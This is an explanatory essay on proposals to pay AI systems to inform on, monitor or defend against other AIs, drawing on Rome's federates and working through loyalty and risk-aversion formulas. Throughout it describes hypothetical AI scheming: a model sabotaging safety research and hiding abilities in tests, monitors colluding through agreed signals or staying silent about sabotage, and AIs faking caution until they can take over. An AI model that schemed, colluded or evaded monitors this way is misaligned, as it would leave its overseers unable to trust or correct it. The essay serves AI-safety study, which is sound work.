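# Paying AI systems to defend against other AI systems, and the precedent of Rome's federates

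## What it means to pay an AI to defend against other AIs

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, propose paying AI systems for help against other AI systems. The payment might be computing time, or money for a cause the system chooses. In return, the system would report on other systems, watch them or act against them. The idea is meant for cases where developers cannot be sure that any of their systems, including the one they pay, share human goals. Rome set a precedent when it hired armed outsiders to fight its enemies.

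Suppose a company uses two AI systems in its research. The first runs experiments meant to make the company's next model safer, but for months its results have been poor and the engineers cannot explain why. Promising methods fail, a bug turns up in the one test that mattered, and each failure looks innocent by itself. The engineers suspect sabotage but cannot prove it. The second system may well know, because it has read the first system's code and exchanged thousands of messages with it. But the company built both systems by much the same methods and does not fully trust the second one either. It therefore offers to set aside money for the second system to spend on any harmless purpose it likes, if it tells what it knows and the information proves true.

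### Misalignment and scheming

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern AI system, rather than writing its goals in directly, by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its behaviour scores well, and more than one underlying goal can produce good scores. *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the standard example of AIs that end up with the goal of making paperclips. If these AIs openly start making paperclips, their developers will quickly modify them or shut them down. They therefore have a reason to escape human control first and, as things stand, little to lose by trying.

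They may also wait. Scheming means strategically pursuing misaligned goals while hiding them from the humans in charge. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tells a story about scheming set in March 2028. An imaginary model called CoCo-Q has taken over the software engineering at a leading AI company. It would like to seize power but judges that it would fail, so most of the time it does its work. Occasionally it sabotages safety research in fields where people find results hard to check, because better research might expose it or change its goals. The company never finds out. In December it deploys a more capable successor, which is also misaligned, and the story ends with AI systems seizing control from humans. Redwood Research does not try to prove that such early schemers will exist, but the story shows why they would be hard to catch,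 since a patient schemer behaves like an honest system nearly every day.

### Why developers use AI to watch AI

AI systems produce too much work for people to check it all. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to read the code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they merge.

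Speed also makes AI systems harder to supervise. In one safety project that Anthropic describes, a group of Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours, sharing findings as they went. That is about twenty working weeks for one person, and a supervisor who reads the record afterwards learns of any sabotage only once it is over. Gaps in expertise add to the problem, because someone who could not have found an improvement will struggle to notice that a system has deliberately left it out. On a standard exercise in making training code run faster, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview model averaged about fifty-two-fold in April 2026.

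The automated reviewer does seem useful. Anthropic found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public site. But those bugs were honest mistakes, so the result doesn't show how well the reviewer would catch a flaw that someone had deliberately hidden, or what it would do if it had a reason to let the flaw pass.

A developer can use an older, weaker model as the monitor because there are better grounds to trust it, but a weak model may miss what a strong one hides. A monitor strong enough for the job was probably trained with the same methods as the system it watches, so any flaw in one may be present in both. The two might then collude against the humans who rely on them to check each other. They could use an agreed signal, such as a mark in a piece of work to request the reviewer's approval, or they might not need to agree on one. *A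 Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares superintelligent AIs to two criminals, questioned separately, who know each other so well that each guesses the alibi the other will choose. Humans could not take part in such a bargain because they cannot reproduce the AIs' reasoning. The argument assumes minds far beyond human level and is weaker for systems near it.

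Payment relies on the opposite possibility, that two misaligned systems want different things. Redwood Research thinks their goals are unlikely to match if they are, in effect, drawn at random from a wide range. CoCo-Q would then have little to gain from a successor that remakes the world to suit the successor's own goals, and a system that gains nothing from another's success might be willing to betray it for payment.

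### The paid defender

A paid defender is an AI system that meets three conditions:

1. It has wants of its own, which need not be the ones its developers intended.
2. Its employer, the party that pays and directs it, offers it something that serves those wants.
3. The service it owes in return is directed at other AI systems.

Another running copy of the same model counts as another system here, because a developer may want one copy to inform on the next.

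*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, offers a working definition of "wants" that doesn't require a theory of machine consciousness: an AI wants a thing if getting it would meaningfully change the AI's behaviour. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs, told Transformer that AIs need only act as if they can make them. The evidence that actual systems meet this standard is thin. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. The model took the offer more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models, so the pay may not have been the part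 of the offer that mattered.

An AI that shares human goals can also guard against other AIs without pay. Anthropic hopes Claude will do this, and its published guidelines call for Claude not to collude in unsafe behaviour with other AIs, including copies of itself, and to report such behaviour to the appropriate humans if they ask. Claude gets no reward for reporting, and if training has produced an AI that shares human goals, none is needed. But a scheming AI would also claim to share those goals, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may turn out less trustworthy than the guidelines describe.

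Tribute is payment for being left alone. Its nearest AI counterpart appears in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay which proposes that developers give an AI whatever it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. If a model cares only about receiving a high score, for example, the developers would give it nearly the full score after each task, plus a small bonus for good work, leaving it little reason to cheat or rebel for more. The model would not have to defend them against other systems in return. The essay concedes that if the recipient is fundamentally opposed to the regime, meeting its basic needs frees its time and energy for organising a revolt. The developers also have to find out what the AI wants. In the essay's test of this with Claude 4.6 Opus, the model mostly denied having preferences, and in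 one of two trials it would not choose between the rewards on offer.

Training can also produce a monitor. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest placing "whistleblower agents" among other agents. Such an agent's objective function, the quantity that training increases, rewards reporting. This reward is a number that shapes the agent's habits, and it works whether or not the agent wants anything. But developers can reward or penalise only what they detect, as the memo *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* points out. Training therefore cannot correct a monitor that keeps quiet about sabotage nobody else has noticed. A promise of payment can still work in that case, if someone can later establish who cooperated and pay accordingly. The distinction between reward and pay is less clear if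 a system has come to want the reward for its own sake, because it can then take the reward as pay.

Finally, a developer can pay an AI to confess its own misalignment. The same memo calls this an amnesty and suggests paying immediately, for instance with computing power in a secure environment. Training can't elicit reliable confessions, because rewarding them would teach every system to confess, whether misaligned or not. But payment could also encourage scheming. Transformer warns that an AI that hears of a $5,000 payment for each proof of past scheming might scheme undetected and save the evidence to sell. Unlike a paid defender, an AI that confesses informs only on itself. One deal may cover both services, though, as Redwood Research would like an early schemer to demonstrate its own misalignment and reveal the signals it would use to collude.

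### Reporting, monitoring and active defence

The harm a paid defender could do to its employer depends largely on its job. Reporting requires the least trust. The system in the opening case tells the company what it already knows, and people decide what to do. It could lie, and a false accusation might lead the company to shut down a sound system, but only if people believed it. Reporting may also be the best use of the payment. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, a set of research notes on such trades, predicts that most of the benefit will come from key pieces of information, such as how misaligned the models are, and only a minority from continuing labour.

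Monitoring is ongoing work. Idowu and colleagues define it as the continuous or periodic observation of actions, messages or logs for signs of collusion. An AI that does this needs standing access to the systems it watches, and its employer comes to depend on it. It also learns which kinds of misconduct get noticed and which don't. Its power lies mostly in what it can leave unreported. A monitor that turns against its employer can do harm without attacking anything, because if it raises no alarm, people who have stopped checking for themselves will assume nothing is wrong.

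In active defence, an AI cuts off another AI's access, stops its programs, or fights it for control of computers and machines. For this it needs permissions and resources, and often the freedom to act before a person can approve. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes the dilemma this creates when an AI has escaped control. Humans who use only AIs that follow simple orders, such as an order to shoot a particular robot, might lose to an opponent that acts at superhuman speed. The alternative is to hand the whole war effort to other AIs, and humans may then have to keep building stronger ones in case another rogue is in hiding. The essay considers the possibility that aligned AIs could fight just as hard for control as misaligned ones. This doesn't reassure the employer of a paid defender, who pays it precisely because nobody knows that it is aligned.

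The payment itself can be dangerous. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues that an AI should not get free control of resources it could use for a takeover. Computing power is a safer reward in a sealed environment than on the open internet. An AI that actively defends against other AIs also receives the means to fight them, which an AI that only informs on them may not need.

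### The federates

Rome hired defenders of this last sort. Its federates (in Latin *foederati*) were groups with a treaty with Rome and, in the late empire, armed outsiders who fought Rome's enemies under their own leaders in return for pay, food or land. They had their own aims, and several of them later became threats to Rome. Redwood Research uses a different historical analogy, which it calls potentially dubious. It compares an AI that sells information to a man in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the army outside will reward him. His work is done once the gate is open, and the main doubt is whether the army will pay him. A federate kept his weapons, comrades and commander after the battle, so the main doubt was whether he would stay loyal. An AI differs from a Gothic war band in many ways, some of which may undermine the comparison. But the comparison raises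 the question of whether paying a defender also gives it the means to become the next threat, which a developer would have to settle before giving an AI more to do than talk.

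## Who has proposed paying AI systems, and for what

Most published proposals would offer money or computing power to an AI system that admits it is misaligned, works honestly or stays out of a takeover. Some also include guarding against other AIs, usually as one item in a longer list. There is less writing about paying AIs for jobs that are closer to fighting.

### Early proposals

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* is unsigned and undated, but Redwood Research listed it in 2025 among the ideas that preceded its own. It proposes two payments. The larger would come after the danger had passed, when people had learned to align AI and could easily find out which earlier systems had cooperated. An AI that had declined to help others take over when its help could have mattered would get a huge amount of whatever it wanted. The smaller is an amnesty payment, made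 immediately to an AI that confesses it is misaligned.

The memo bases the payment for a confession on what developers would pay to learn that a particular model is misaligned, which it suggests could be tens of thousands of dollars or more. The later payment is harder to set. Under one formula, an AI that cut the risk of catastrophe by a given number of percentage points would receive the same percentage of all future resources. Humans could still benefit at that rate, since most people would rather have half of the future for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. But according to the memo, probably no one could credibly promise so much. It proposes promising instead that cooperation will be comfortably worth the AI's while, and deciding the amount later.

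These offers are for systems of roughly human ability, which could do a great deal of safety research but could not seize power themselves. Such a system might still hope that a successor with the same goals would seize power later. The memo therefore proposes that developers vary the training, for example by changing the order of the data, so that two misaligned generations at least have different goals. Nobody knows whether this can be done cheaply. The memo deliberately argues its case strongly, but its guess is that the whole scheme matters 100 to 1,000 times less than alignment. That range is not based on a calculation, but it shows that payment is meant as a backstop for cases where alignment has failed.

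Lukas Finnveden, now an analyst at Redwood Research, suggested in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) that companies make a wider promise. They would reconstruct their old models once researchers can tell what those models wanted, then give them the means to pursue any long-term goals that could still be met, up to the value of fair pay. The promise would cover ordinary good work as well as work against takeover, such as alignment research. Finnveden argues that it would cost little if alignment succeeds, because an aligned AI would return the money or spend it in ways its developers approve of.

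He would also pay an AI for revealing that it is misaligned. One reason he gives for making that payment large is that a model that confesses may never work again, and so would lose future pay and chances to influence events. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer that, for much the same reason, even a deal that goes roughly to plan could be bad for the AI, since its developers may alter it or hold it back from use. Finnveden would set the payment according to what the AI loses. That could cost far more than the memo's tens of thousands of dollars if the AI expected a long and influential career.

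Kokotajlo (2024), in a proposal written later the same month, gave the job to a team inside an AI company with its own budget. The company would train its models to recognise a special prompt that asks whether they consent to a task, and to answer yes, no or "other". Any answer except yes would lead to an investigation, mainly to tell a real objection from random noise or from a model acting out science fiction. Kokotajlo expects many false alarms at first. A model with a genuine objection would receive some protection, such as continued existence on a small server cut off from the internet. In return for its cooperation, the team would spend part of its budget on what the model wanted, but would refuse requests that might help a takeover. A language model might say, for instance, that its only wish is to have its weights, the numbers that make it up, released to the public.

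Kokotajlo suggests a little pay for honesty and good conduct, and more for models that solve alignment problems or "red-team" the company's control systems (attack them to find weak points). Among the services in these early proposals, red-teaming is the closest to hired defence, because safeguards that one misaligned AI has failed to break have a better chance of stopping another. But the AI attacks only its employer's defences, with permission, and does not fight other AIs.

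### Redwood Research's deal with CoCo-Q

The most detailed proposal is an essay that Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris wrote for Redwood Research in June 2025. In its story, a company cannot tell that its model CoCo-Q is scheming, because tools for reading a model's internal workings have disappointed and CoCo-Q may be hiding its abilities in safety tests. Neither the company's leaders nor governments see a reason to slow down, because no major incident has occurred. CoCo-Q has found security holes in its data centre but no way to use them that is worth the risk of getting caught. Its successor, CoCo-R, can automate all of AI research, and deploying it leads to the takeover.

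The three researchers think a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented that ending. The company would have learned that its methods were producing schemers, which might have stopped it from deploying CoCo-R. It would also have had honest help with safety research in the meantime. In return, CoCo-Q would have received a donation for its own purposes. A foundation would have held the money and paid out most of it later, once people could check how CoCo-Q had behaved.

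The deal is for "early" schemers, which Redwood Research defines as misaligned AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, whether directly or through a successor that serves their goals. An early schemer has little chance of success to give up, so it should accept a smaller payment than a stronger AI would. *Agenda*, an undated plan for the institutions needed to trade with misaligned AIs, imagines an AI that puts its chance of taking over the world at 20% and offers not to try in return for a fifth of everything. The developers then reveal defences it had not known about, which reduce its chance to 5% and its share accordingly. Another AI in the same plan has a 99.9% chance and asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe.

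An early schemer's other prospects are also poor, because more capable models will soon replace it. To keep its influence, it needs a successor to take power and then further its goals. A successor that does not share those goals might still reward past help, but the two cannot agree on terms before the successor exists. The early schemer could also try to shape its successor's training in secret, but it would have to succeed at alignment where its own developers had failed. Redwood Research guesses that a schemer's prospects improve sharply once it can fully automate AI research. Deals may therefore become more expensive at about the time they matter most.

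The list of services that Redwood Research would buy mixes duties towards the employer with help against other AIs:

| Service | Whose conduct it concerns |
|---|---|
| Demonstrate its own misalignment, for example by reasoning covertly | The AI itself |
| Stop sabotaging safety research and tests of what models can do | Mainly the AI itself |
| Stop sabotaging the monitoring of models | Other AIs |
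| Stop corrupting the feedback that trains the next model | Other AIs |
| Reveal the signals used for collusion | Other AIs, including its own copies |
| Report security holes it knows about | Any AI that might exploit them |
| Offer strategic advice and research ideas | No particular AI |
| Not misuse the access it has | The AI itself |
| Not try to take over the company | The AI itself |

CoCo-Q acts as a paid defender when it is paid to monitor, to train the next model and to reveal collusion. It already has the first two jobs, so the company would be paying it to do them properly. Revealing collusion is different because CoCo-Q knows the signals and the company doesn't. If one copy reveals a signal, it exposes every other copy that relies on it. Paying for CoCo-Q's promise not to take over the company is closer to paying tribute.

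Some models would accept the deal even though they had nothing useful to offer. A model might never have sabotaged anything, or it might scheme only while playing a certain character and forget the bargain in other settings. Redwood Research would therefore normally pay only AIs that are scheming and can help. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay raised the opposite problem, that a misaligned AI may be unable to prove its misalignment to sceptics. If so, the company could pay for a true confession and still fail to persuade anyone to delay the next model.

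### How much the promise might achieve

In August 2025 Finnveden tried to quantify the idea. He values information above continuing labour, because evidence that a model is misaligned shows developers that their methods are failing, which affects every later decision. Labour is easier to replace, because a few good examples of honest work may be enough to train other models to imitate it. He suggested that a company might let an AI decide how to spend $1 billion in return for convincing evidence that it was misaligned, as long as the spending did not make AI takeover more likely.

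His estimate concerns a leading company that pledges 10% of its equity to pay AIs. It multiplies five guesses:

15% × 50% × 17% × 20% × 55% ≈ 0.14%

The 15% is the chance that the pledge persuades a given AI to cooperate when it otherwise would not. Finnveden halves this because another AI might have helped anyway. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, each with a 20% chance of cooperating unpaid. The chance that at least one helps is 49%. If the pledge raises each kind's chance to 35%, the chance that at least one helps rises to 73%. With ten kinds at 50% each, at least one is almost certain to help unpaid, so the pledge adds almost nothing.

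The 17% means that cooperation would lower the risk of takeover by 17 percentage points, from about 50%, in a world where AIs often hide misaligned goals. The last two factors account for the chance that the world is not like that and the chance that developers would discover the scheming without paying. Multiplying all the factors together, the estimate is that the pledge lowers the risk by 0.14 percentage points. Finnveden puts the overall risk of takeover at about 20%, so the pledge removes about 0.7% of that risk, which he rounds to 1%.

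Finnveden warns against taking the figures at face value, and they leave out what the pledge would cost. They also partly conflict with his view that information matters most, since about 10 of the 17 points come from help with tasks such as monitoring and only about 7 from confessions. A confession that convinced people would be worth 20 points, but he gives it only a one-in-three chance of doing so, because many would dismiss it as one more odd answer to an odd prompt. Redwood Research's reader raised the same difficulty. If confessions fail to convince, the case for payment depends more on AIs that guard against other AIs. Even then, a company's monitoring of its own systems does nothing about a rival's systems, however well it is done.

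Later proposals try to make AIs cheaper to pay. Forethought argued in June 2026 that leading companies should consider training their AIs to dislike risk, so that a misaligned one would take a modest but likely payment over a gamble on rebellion. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* has a similar aim, but says cheap rewards are unlikely to keep people safe once the AIs receiving them are vastly more powerful than humanity. Both proposals would pay an AI mainly for its own restraint, and neither depends on AIs watching one another.

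### Paying for reports and for active defence

Few people have proposed paying AIs to inform on one another. Transformer reported in 2026 that alignment researchers would like models to "snitch on other model instances" that misbehave, and suggested that a deal might get them to do so. But its detailed example was an AI that admits to tampering with its own safety tests. Kokotajlo wants AIs to volunteer anything that humans would benefit from knowing, which could include another system's sabotage, though he does not discuss that case. Redwood Research's payment for collusion signals is more specific, but it buys a means of detecting misconduct rather than a report that a particular AI has misbehaved.

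In June 2023, Carl Shulman, who has written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the treatment of digital minds, described something close to a reward for informers in an interview with Patel about AI takeover, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman argued that AIs that conspire face a problem no human conspirators have had, because training can give a higher rating to any AI that reveals identifiable evidence of the plot. A communist spy on the Manhattan Project could do good work for years and keep his loyalties, because nobody was adjusting his brain, as training adjusts an AI, each time he helped the project by accident.

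However, this is a training signal, like the one Idowu and colleagues suggest for their whistleblower agents, rather than pay. Shulman also pointed out that having one AI police others fails if all of them want a takeover and can act together. A bribe might break up such an alliance by giving one member a reason to stay out, but only if that member expects to get more from humans than from the other AIs. Elsewhere Bostrom and Shulman argue, in a passage that Forethought quotes, that misaligned AIs may deserve compensation for the restrictions humans place on them for public safety. This compensation would not depend on whether they inform on other AIs.

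Paid active defence has even less support. None of these proposals would hire one AI to shut down another or fight it for control of machines, and the precautions they recommend weigh against doing so. The memo rules out any payment that an AI could use for a takeover. Shulman told Patel that, given enough time, he would rather divide alignment research among many smaller models than give it to a few very intelligent ones, because a small model working alone would find it harder to build a serious cyberweapon in its spare time. He accepts that the research would go more slowly. An AI hired to fight a capable opponent would need the strength and freedom of action that this arrangement withholds. Rome's federates had both, so they resemble a kind of defender that these proposals do not ask for. Among the proposed services, the closest match to the federates is the monitor, which holds a lasting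 position of trust but has no weapons.

### What companies have paid

Practice has lagged well behind these ideas. In June 2025 Redwood Research described deals with early schemers as still only an idea, and called for a foundation that could hold an AI's money. A year later researchers were asking for much the same groundwork. Finnveden and two collaborators at Forethought wanted leading companies to adopt formal honesty policies, under which they would mark genuine offers in a way the AI could trust. Everyone who spoke to Transformer about such deals favoured regular experiments in which people actually pay the AI.

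One such payment did involve an AI company. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and Fish, of Anthropic, donated $4,000 on behalf of Claude 3 Opus. The donation was a reward for the model's objections to its own work rather than for information about any other AI, and it was less than half the lowest amount suggested in the memo for a single confession.

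## When a paid defender gains more by staying loyal

How much a developer must pay an AI depends on the AI's outside option, which is what it can expect to get if it refuses the deal or breaks it. A $4,000 donation might keep one defender loyal, while even half the universe might not be enough for another. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* expresses the choice as an inequality, and several later proposals in effect change one of its terms. The inequality assumes that the AI multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the higher total. Real systems would do this only roughly, but the inequality still shows which facts about a defender matter and by how much.

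### The loyalty condition

Four quantities go into the choice:

- C is the value to the AI of its pay.
- T is the value to it of a takeover.
- P is the chance that humans stay in control if it is loyal.
- d is the amount by which its defection lowers that chance.

All four are the AI's own estimates, so a defence it doesn't know about may stop a rebellion but cannot discourage one.

The memo counts as zero the outcome in which the AI defects, humans keep control anyway and the AI gets no pay. Suppose for now that the AI fully trusts the promise. If it stays loyal, humans keep control with probability P and pay it. With probability 1 − P they lose control despite its help, and it gets whatever that takeover is worth to it. The expected value of loyalty is therefore:

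P·C + (1 − P)·T

If it defects, the chance of a takeover rises by d, and it gets nothing when humans win:

(1 − P + d)·T

The term (1 − P)·T appears in both expressions and cancels, because the AI benefits from those takeovers whether or not it helped to bring them about. It stays loyal if:

P·C > d·T

Dividing by P gives the minimum price: the pay must be worth more than T·d/P.

The memo writes the condition differently because it starts from the chance that humans win despite the defection, which is P − d. Its version is:

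(P − d)·C > d·(T − C)

Multiplying out the brackets gives P·C − d·C > d·T − d·C. The term d·C cancels, which leaves the same condition as before.

### Linear preferences

Suppose an AI has linear preferences, meaning that it values each further unit of resources as much as the last. It thinks humans have an 85% chance of keeping control if it stays loyal, and that its defection would lower this by 5 percentage points. To gain more by staying loyal, it must be paid more than 0.05/0.85, or about 6%, of the resources a takeover would bring. If its defection would lower the chance by 40 points, the figure is about 47%.

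These prices assume that the AI is certain it will be paid if humans win. If it thinks the promise has only a probability q of being kept, the condition becomes q·P·C > d·T, and the price rises by a factor of 1/q. At q = 25%, the 6% becomes about 24%, which is enormous but possible in principle. The 47% becomes about 188%, so no offer is large enough if a takeover would give the AI everything.

Even small services require large payments on these terms. In an example from Forethought, a risk-neutral AI, which values a gamble at its average result, has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Developers ask it to settle a mathematical conjecture that matters for safety, and doing so would reduce that chance to 49%. Here P is 0.51 and d is 0.01, so the developers would have to offer it almost 2% of the universe for one piece of research.

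The same arithmetic applies to the humans. If they pay a share s of all resources to a loyal AI, they can expect to keep P·(1 − s), compared with P − d if it defects. They gain from the deal only if s is less than d/P. But d/P is also the least that an AI with linear preferences will accept when a takeover would give it everything. If people's preferences are linear too, no share leaves both sides better off, and any doubt about the promise rules out a deal. A bargain becomes possible if people have diminishing returns to resources, as most do according to the memo. It also becomes possible if the AI has diminishing returns, or if a takeover is worth little to it.

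A paid defender may well be in that last position, because the takeover it could assist is usually another system's. If a monitor lets another system seize power, and that system's rule serves the monitor's goals only a tenth as well as the monitor's own rule would, then T is a tenth as large and the price drops from 47% to about 5%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to care whether the defender and the AIs it watches share the same goals.

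### Satiable preferences

The memo suggests that a misaligned AI might be wholly dissatisfied if it received nothing and fully satisfied if it received $1 trillion, or perhaps a trillion times that. Even the larger sum could be a small part of what an advanced civilisation would own. For an AI like this, C can be close to T even though the payment is tiny compared with what a takeover would bring it.

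If a modest payment gives the AI 90% of the satisfaction it would get from a takeover, then C = 0.9 and T = 1. With P = 0.85 and full trust, the expected value of pay from staying loyal is 0.765, and the AI stays loyal for any d below that.

| Fall in humans' chance if the AI defects (d) | AI's trust in the promise | Pay needed with linear preferences, as a share of a takeover's value | Does a modest payment work with satiable preferences? |
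|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100% | 6% | Yes |
| 40 points | 100% | 47% | Yes |
| 5 points | 25% | 24% | Yes |
| 40 points | 25% | 188% | No |

In the bottom row, distrust reduces the expected value of the pay to about 0.19, well below 0.4. More money would barely help, because even fully satisfying the AI would raise that value only to about 0.21. The AI would need to believe the promise had at least a 53% chance of being kept. For satiable defenders, then, trust soon matters more than the size of the payment.

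The table also holds only if defectors go unpaid, which a monitor's employer cannot take for granted. A monitor that lets sabotage pass might collect its wages if humans win and benefit from the takeover if they lose. If nobody would ever discover its defection, even afterwards, the condition reduces to C > T, meaning the monitor stays loyal only if it prefers its pay to a takeover. A 50% chance of discovery would be enough to keep the satiable AI loyal in the first two rows. Forethought makes the related point that when work is hard to judge, the AI must think it is more likely to be paid for good work than either to rebel successfully or to be paid for bad work.

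### Training an AI to dislike risk

Developers do not know whether their AIs will have satiable preferences. Forethought proposes training them so that money and computing power have diminishing value to them, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Its preferred target is constant absolute risk aversion, which has the formula:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and u is how much the AI values that wealth. The coefficient α sets how strongly the AI dislikes risk. In Forethought's main example, α is 0.01, so u is 0.63 for $100 and 0.98 for $394, and it never exceeds 1.

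Suppose this AI has an even chance of taking over the universe and would have nothing if it failed. It thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay it for cooperating. It cooperates if:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

The payment x that satisfies this is about $394. If the AI expects a return of 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

In the loyalty condition, C and T are both close to 1 and nearly cancel, which leaves a comparison of probabilities. If p is the chance of being paid for loyalty and s is the chance of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − s)). When p is 90% and s is 50%, the minimum is about $81. As p falls towards s, the required payment rises without limit, and when p is no higher than s, the AI rebels however much it is offered.

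"Constant" means that the AI's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change with its wealth. This matters for a salaried defender, because under many other kinds of risk aversion the AI would become bolder as its savings grew. The coefficient, α, doesn't have to be exact. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost neutral about gambles of $1,000, but $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, would still buy its cooperation. Forethought thinks this could be affordable for very capable AIs. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because an extremely cautious AI would prefer a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly.

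### Where risk aversion could fail

Forethought accepts that the proposal cannot restrain an AI that is almost certain it would win. The proposal is meant for earlier AIs, which may suspect that an apparent chance to seize power is a test. It could work even on very powerful AIs that expect to win, as long as they think payment is even more likely than winning.

It is less certain that training can produce such an AI. In one suggested method, developers offer an AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, train it towards the formula's answer, and pay out its winnings for it to spend. Developers can easily tell whether the AI chose correctly, which they often can't with research or code. But nobody can safely offer a real chance at world domination in training, so developers have to hope that caution learned on small sums carries over to larger stakes. Forethought suggests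 training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, though it admits that a huge gap would remain. An AI that was already scheming for large stakes could also fake caution until it saw its chance.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such training carries over. According to Forethought's summary, caution learned at low stakes extended substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes under several training methods. This is encouraging, but it is not an independent check on Forethought's proposal, because Elliott Thornley worked on the experiments and co-wrote the proposal with William MacAskill. Choices in an experiment may also be a poor guide to what a scheming AI would do with a real opportunity.

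Some models already show slight signs of the desired risk aversion without special training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty when the stakes were $10, and roughly 15% when they were $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol was neutral at the lower stakes and would give up about 8% at the higher, while two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral throughout. The researchers are unsure why the models differ, but suggest that the stronger ones may be reproducing human habits from their training data.

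This caution is far too weak for Forethought's purpose. Forethought's milder example AI, the one that costs $3.94 million, would accept about $700,000 for certain instead of an even chance of $20 million, giving up about 93% of the average value. An AI that never gave up more than 15% of the average value would still demand over 40% of the universe to give up an even chance of all of it. Because caution rises with the stakes, a test at one scale also cannot establish a model's attitude at another, as the benchmark's researchers warn.

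Strong risk aversion might also make an AI a poor defender. Forethought notes that an AI that cares enormously about avoiding a disaster may disobey an instruction that makes it slightly more likely, even if following the instruction would almost certainly do great good. An AI defending a data centre might face that choice constantly, though a reporter seldom does.

### Satisfying the cheap wants

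*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, which Redwood Research published, proposes giving an AI things it already wants that take little to provide, as long as it appears to cooperate. To find the right amount, developers would run honest experiments in which the AI chooses between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whichever of these things it wants most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent, then give it that amount for each task.

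An AI whose wants all take few resources to satisfy should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is at least 0.99 times the probability it assigns to being paid. If it is 80% confident of being paid, it would need about a 79% chance of success. This threshold follows from the loyalty condition with C set to 0.99. The method can misjudge an overconfident AI, because the experiment uses lottery odds, while an AI considering a takeover would rely on its view of its own abilities.

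Part of the case rests on a comparison with dogs. A hungry dog works for food when the trainer controls the food and can see what the dog is doing. Out of sight, or near a spilled bag of food, it is less helpful than a fed dog. An AI monitor often works out of sight, because people hired it to check what they cannot check themselves. Satisfying its wants also leaves a rival with less to tempt it with. But a contented AI may not try very hard, even with a small bonus for good work. Developers could train it to try harder, but according to the essay, such training might leave it less satisfied with cheap rewards or less afraid of losing them.

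The harder problem is an AI with some wants that take few resources to satisfy and others that take many. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI is likely to have such a mix. A person can get enough oxygen and still have a limitless want to improve the world, so their wants as a whole can't be satisfied. A single limitless goal would give an AI a use for all the resources in the universe. Even a limited goal might. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep using resources to become more certain that the car was red, and to build defences to stop anyone from painting it blue.

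The argument is correct about what the AI would take if it risked nothing by doing so. When there is a risk, loyalty depends on how much the AI's remaining wants are worth compared with what it could lose. The earlier figures of C = 0.9 and T = 1 fit an insatiable AI that gets 90% of its satisfaction from wants that take few resources to satisfy and needs the universe for the other 10%. With full trust, this AI stays loyal at any d below 0.765, but at d = 0.8 it would defect to get the last 10%. *If Anyone Builds It* is about superintelligence, for which a takeover may carry almost no risk, and the argument is much stronger in that case.

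The result also requires that the AI can lose its pay. The essay considers an AI whose wants are 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitious. It warns that satisfying the 90% would leave the ambitious 10% driving nearly everything the AI does, though the cheap wants would still make it anxious not to get caught. That restraint lasts only while the AI would lose its rewards for misconduct. If the developers had permanently provided for its cheap wants, it would lose nothing from a failed rebellion, and any chance of serving the ambitious 10% would be worth taking.

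### A rival offer from other AIs

The other AIs may also pay. Let R be the extra value to the defender of a reward that they give it for defecting, on top of what their takeover is worth to it anyway. It collects R if it defects and humans lose control, which happens with probability 1 − P + d. The loyalty condition becomes:

P·C > d·T + (1 − P + d)·R

A defector can expect the rival's reward after any successful takeover, including one that would have succeeded without the defection. The reward can therefore tempt even a defender whose help makes little difference. With P at 0.85, a reward worth a tenth of a takeover raises the linear price from about 6% to 8% when d is 0.05, and from 47% to about 54% when d is 0.4.

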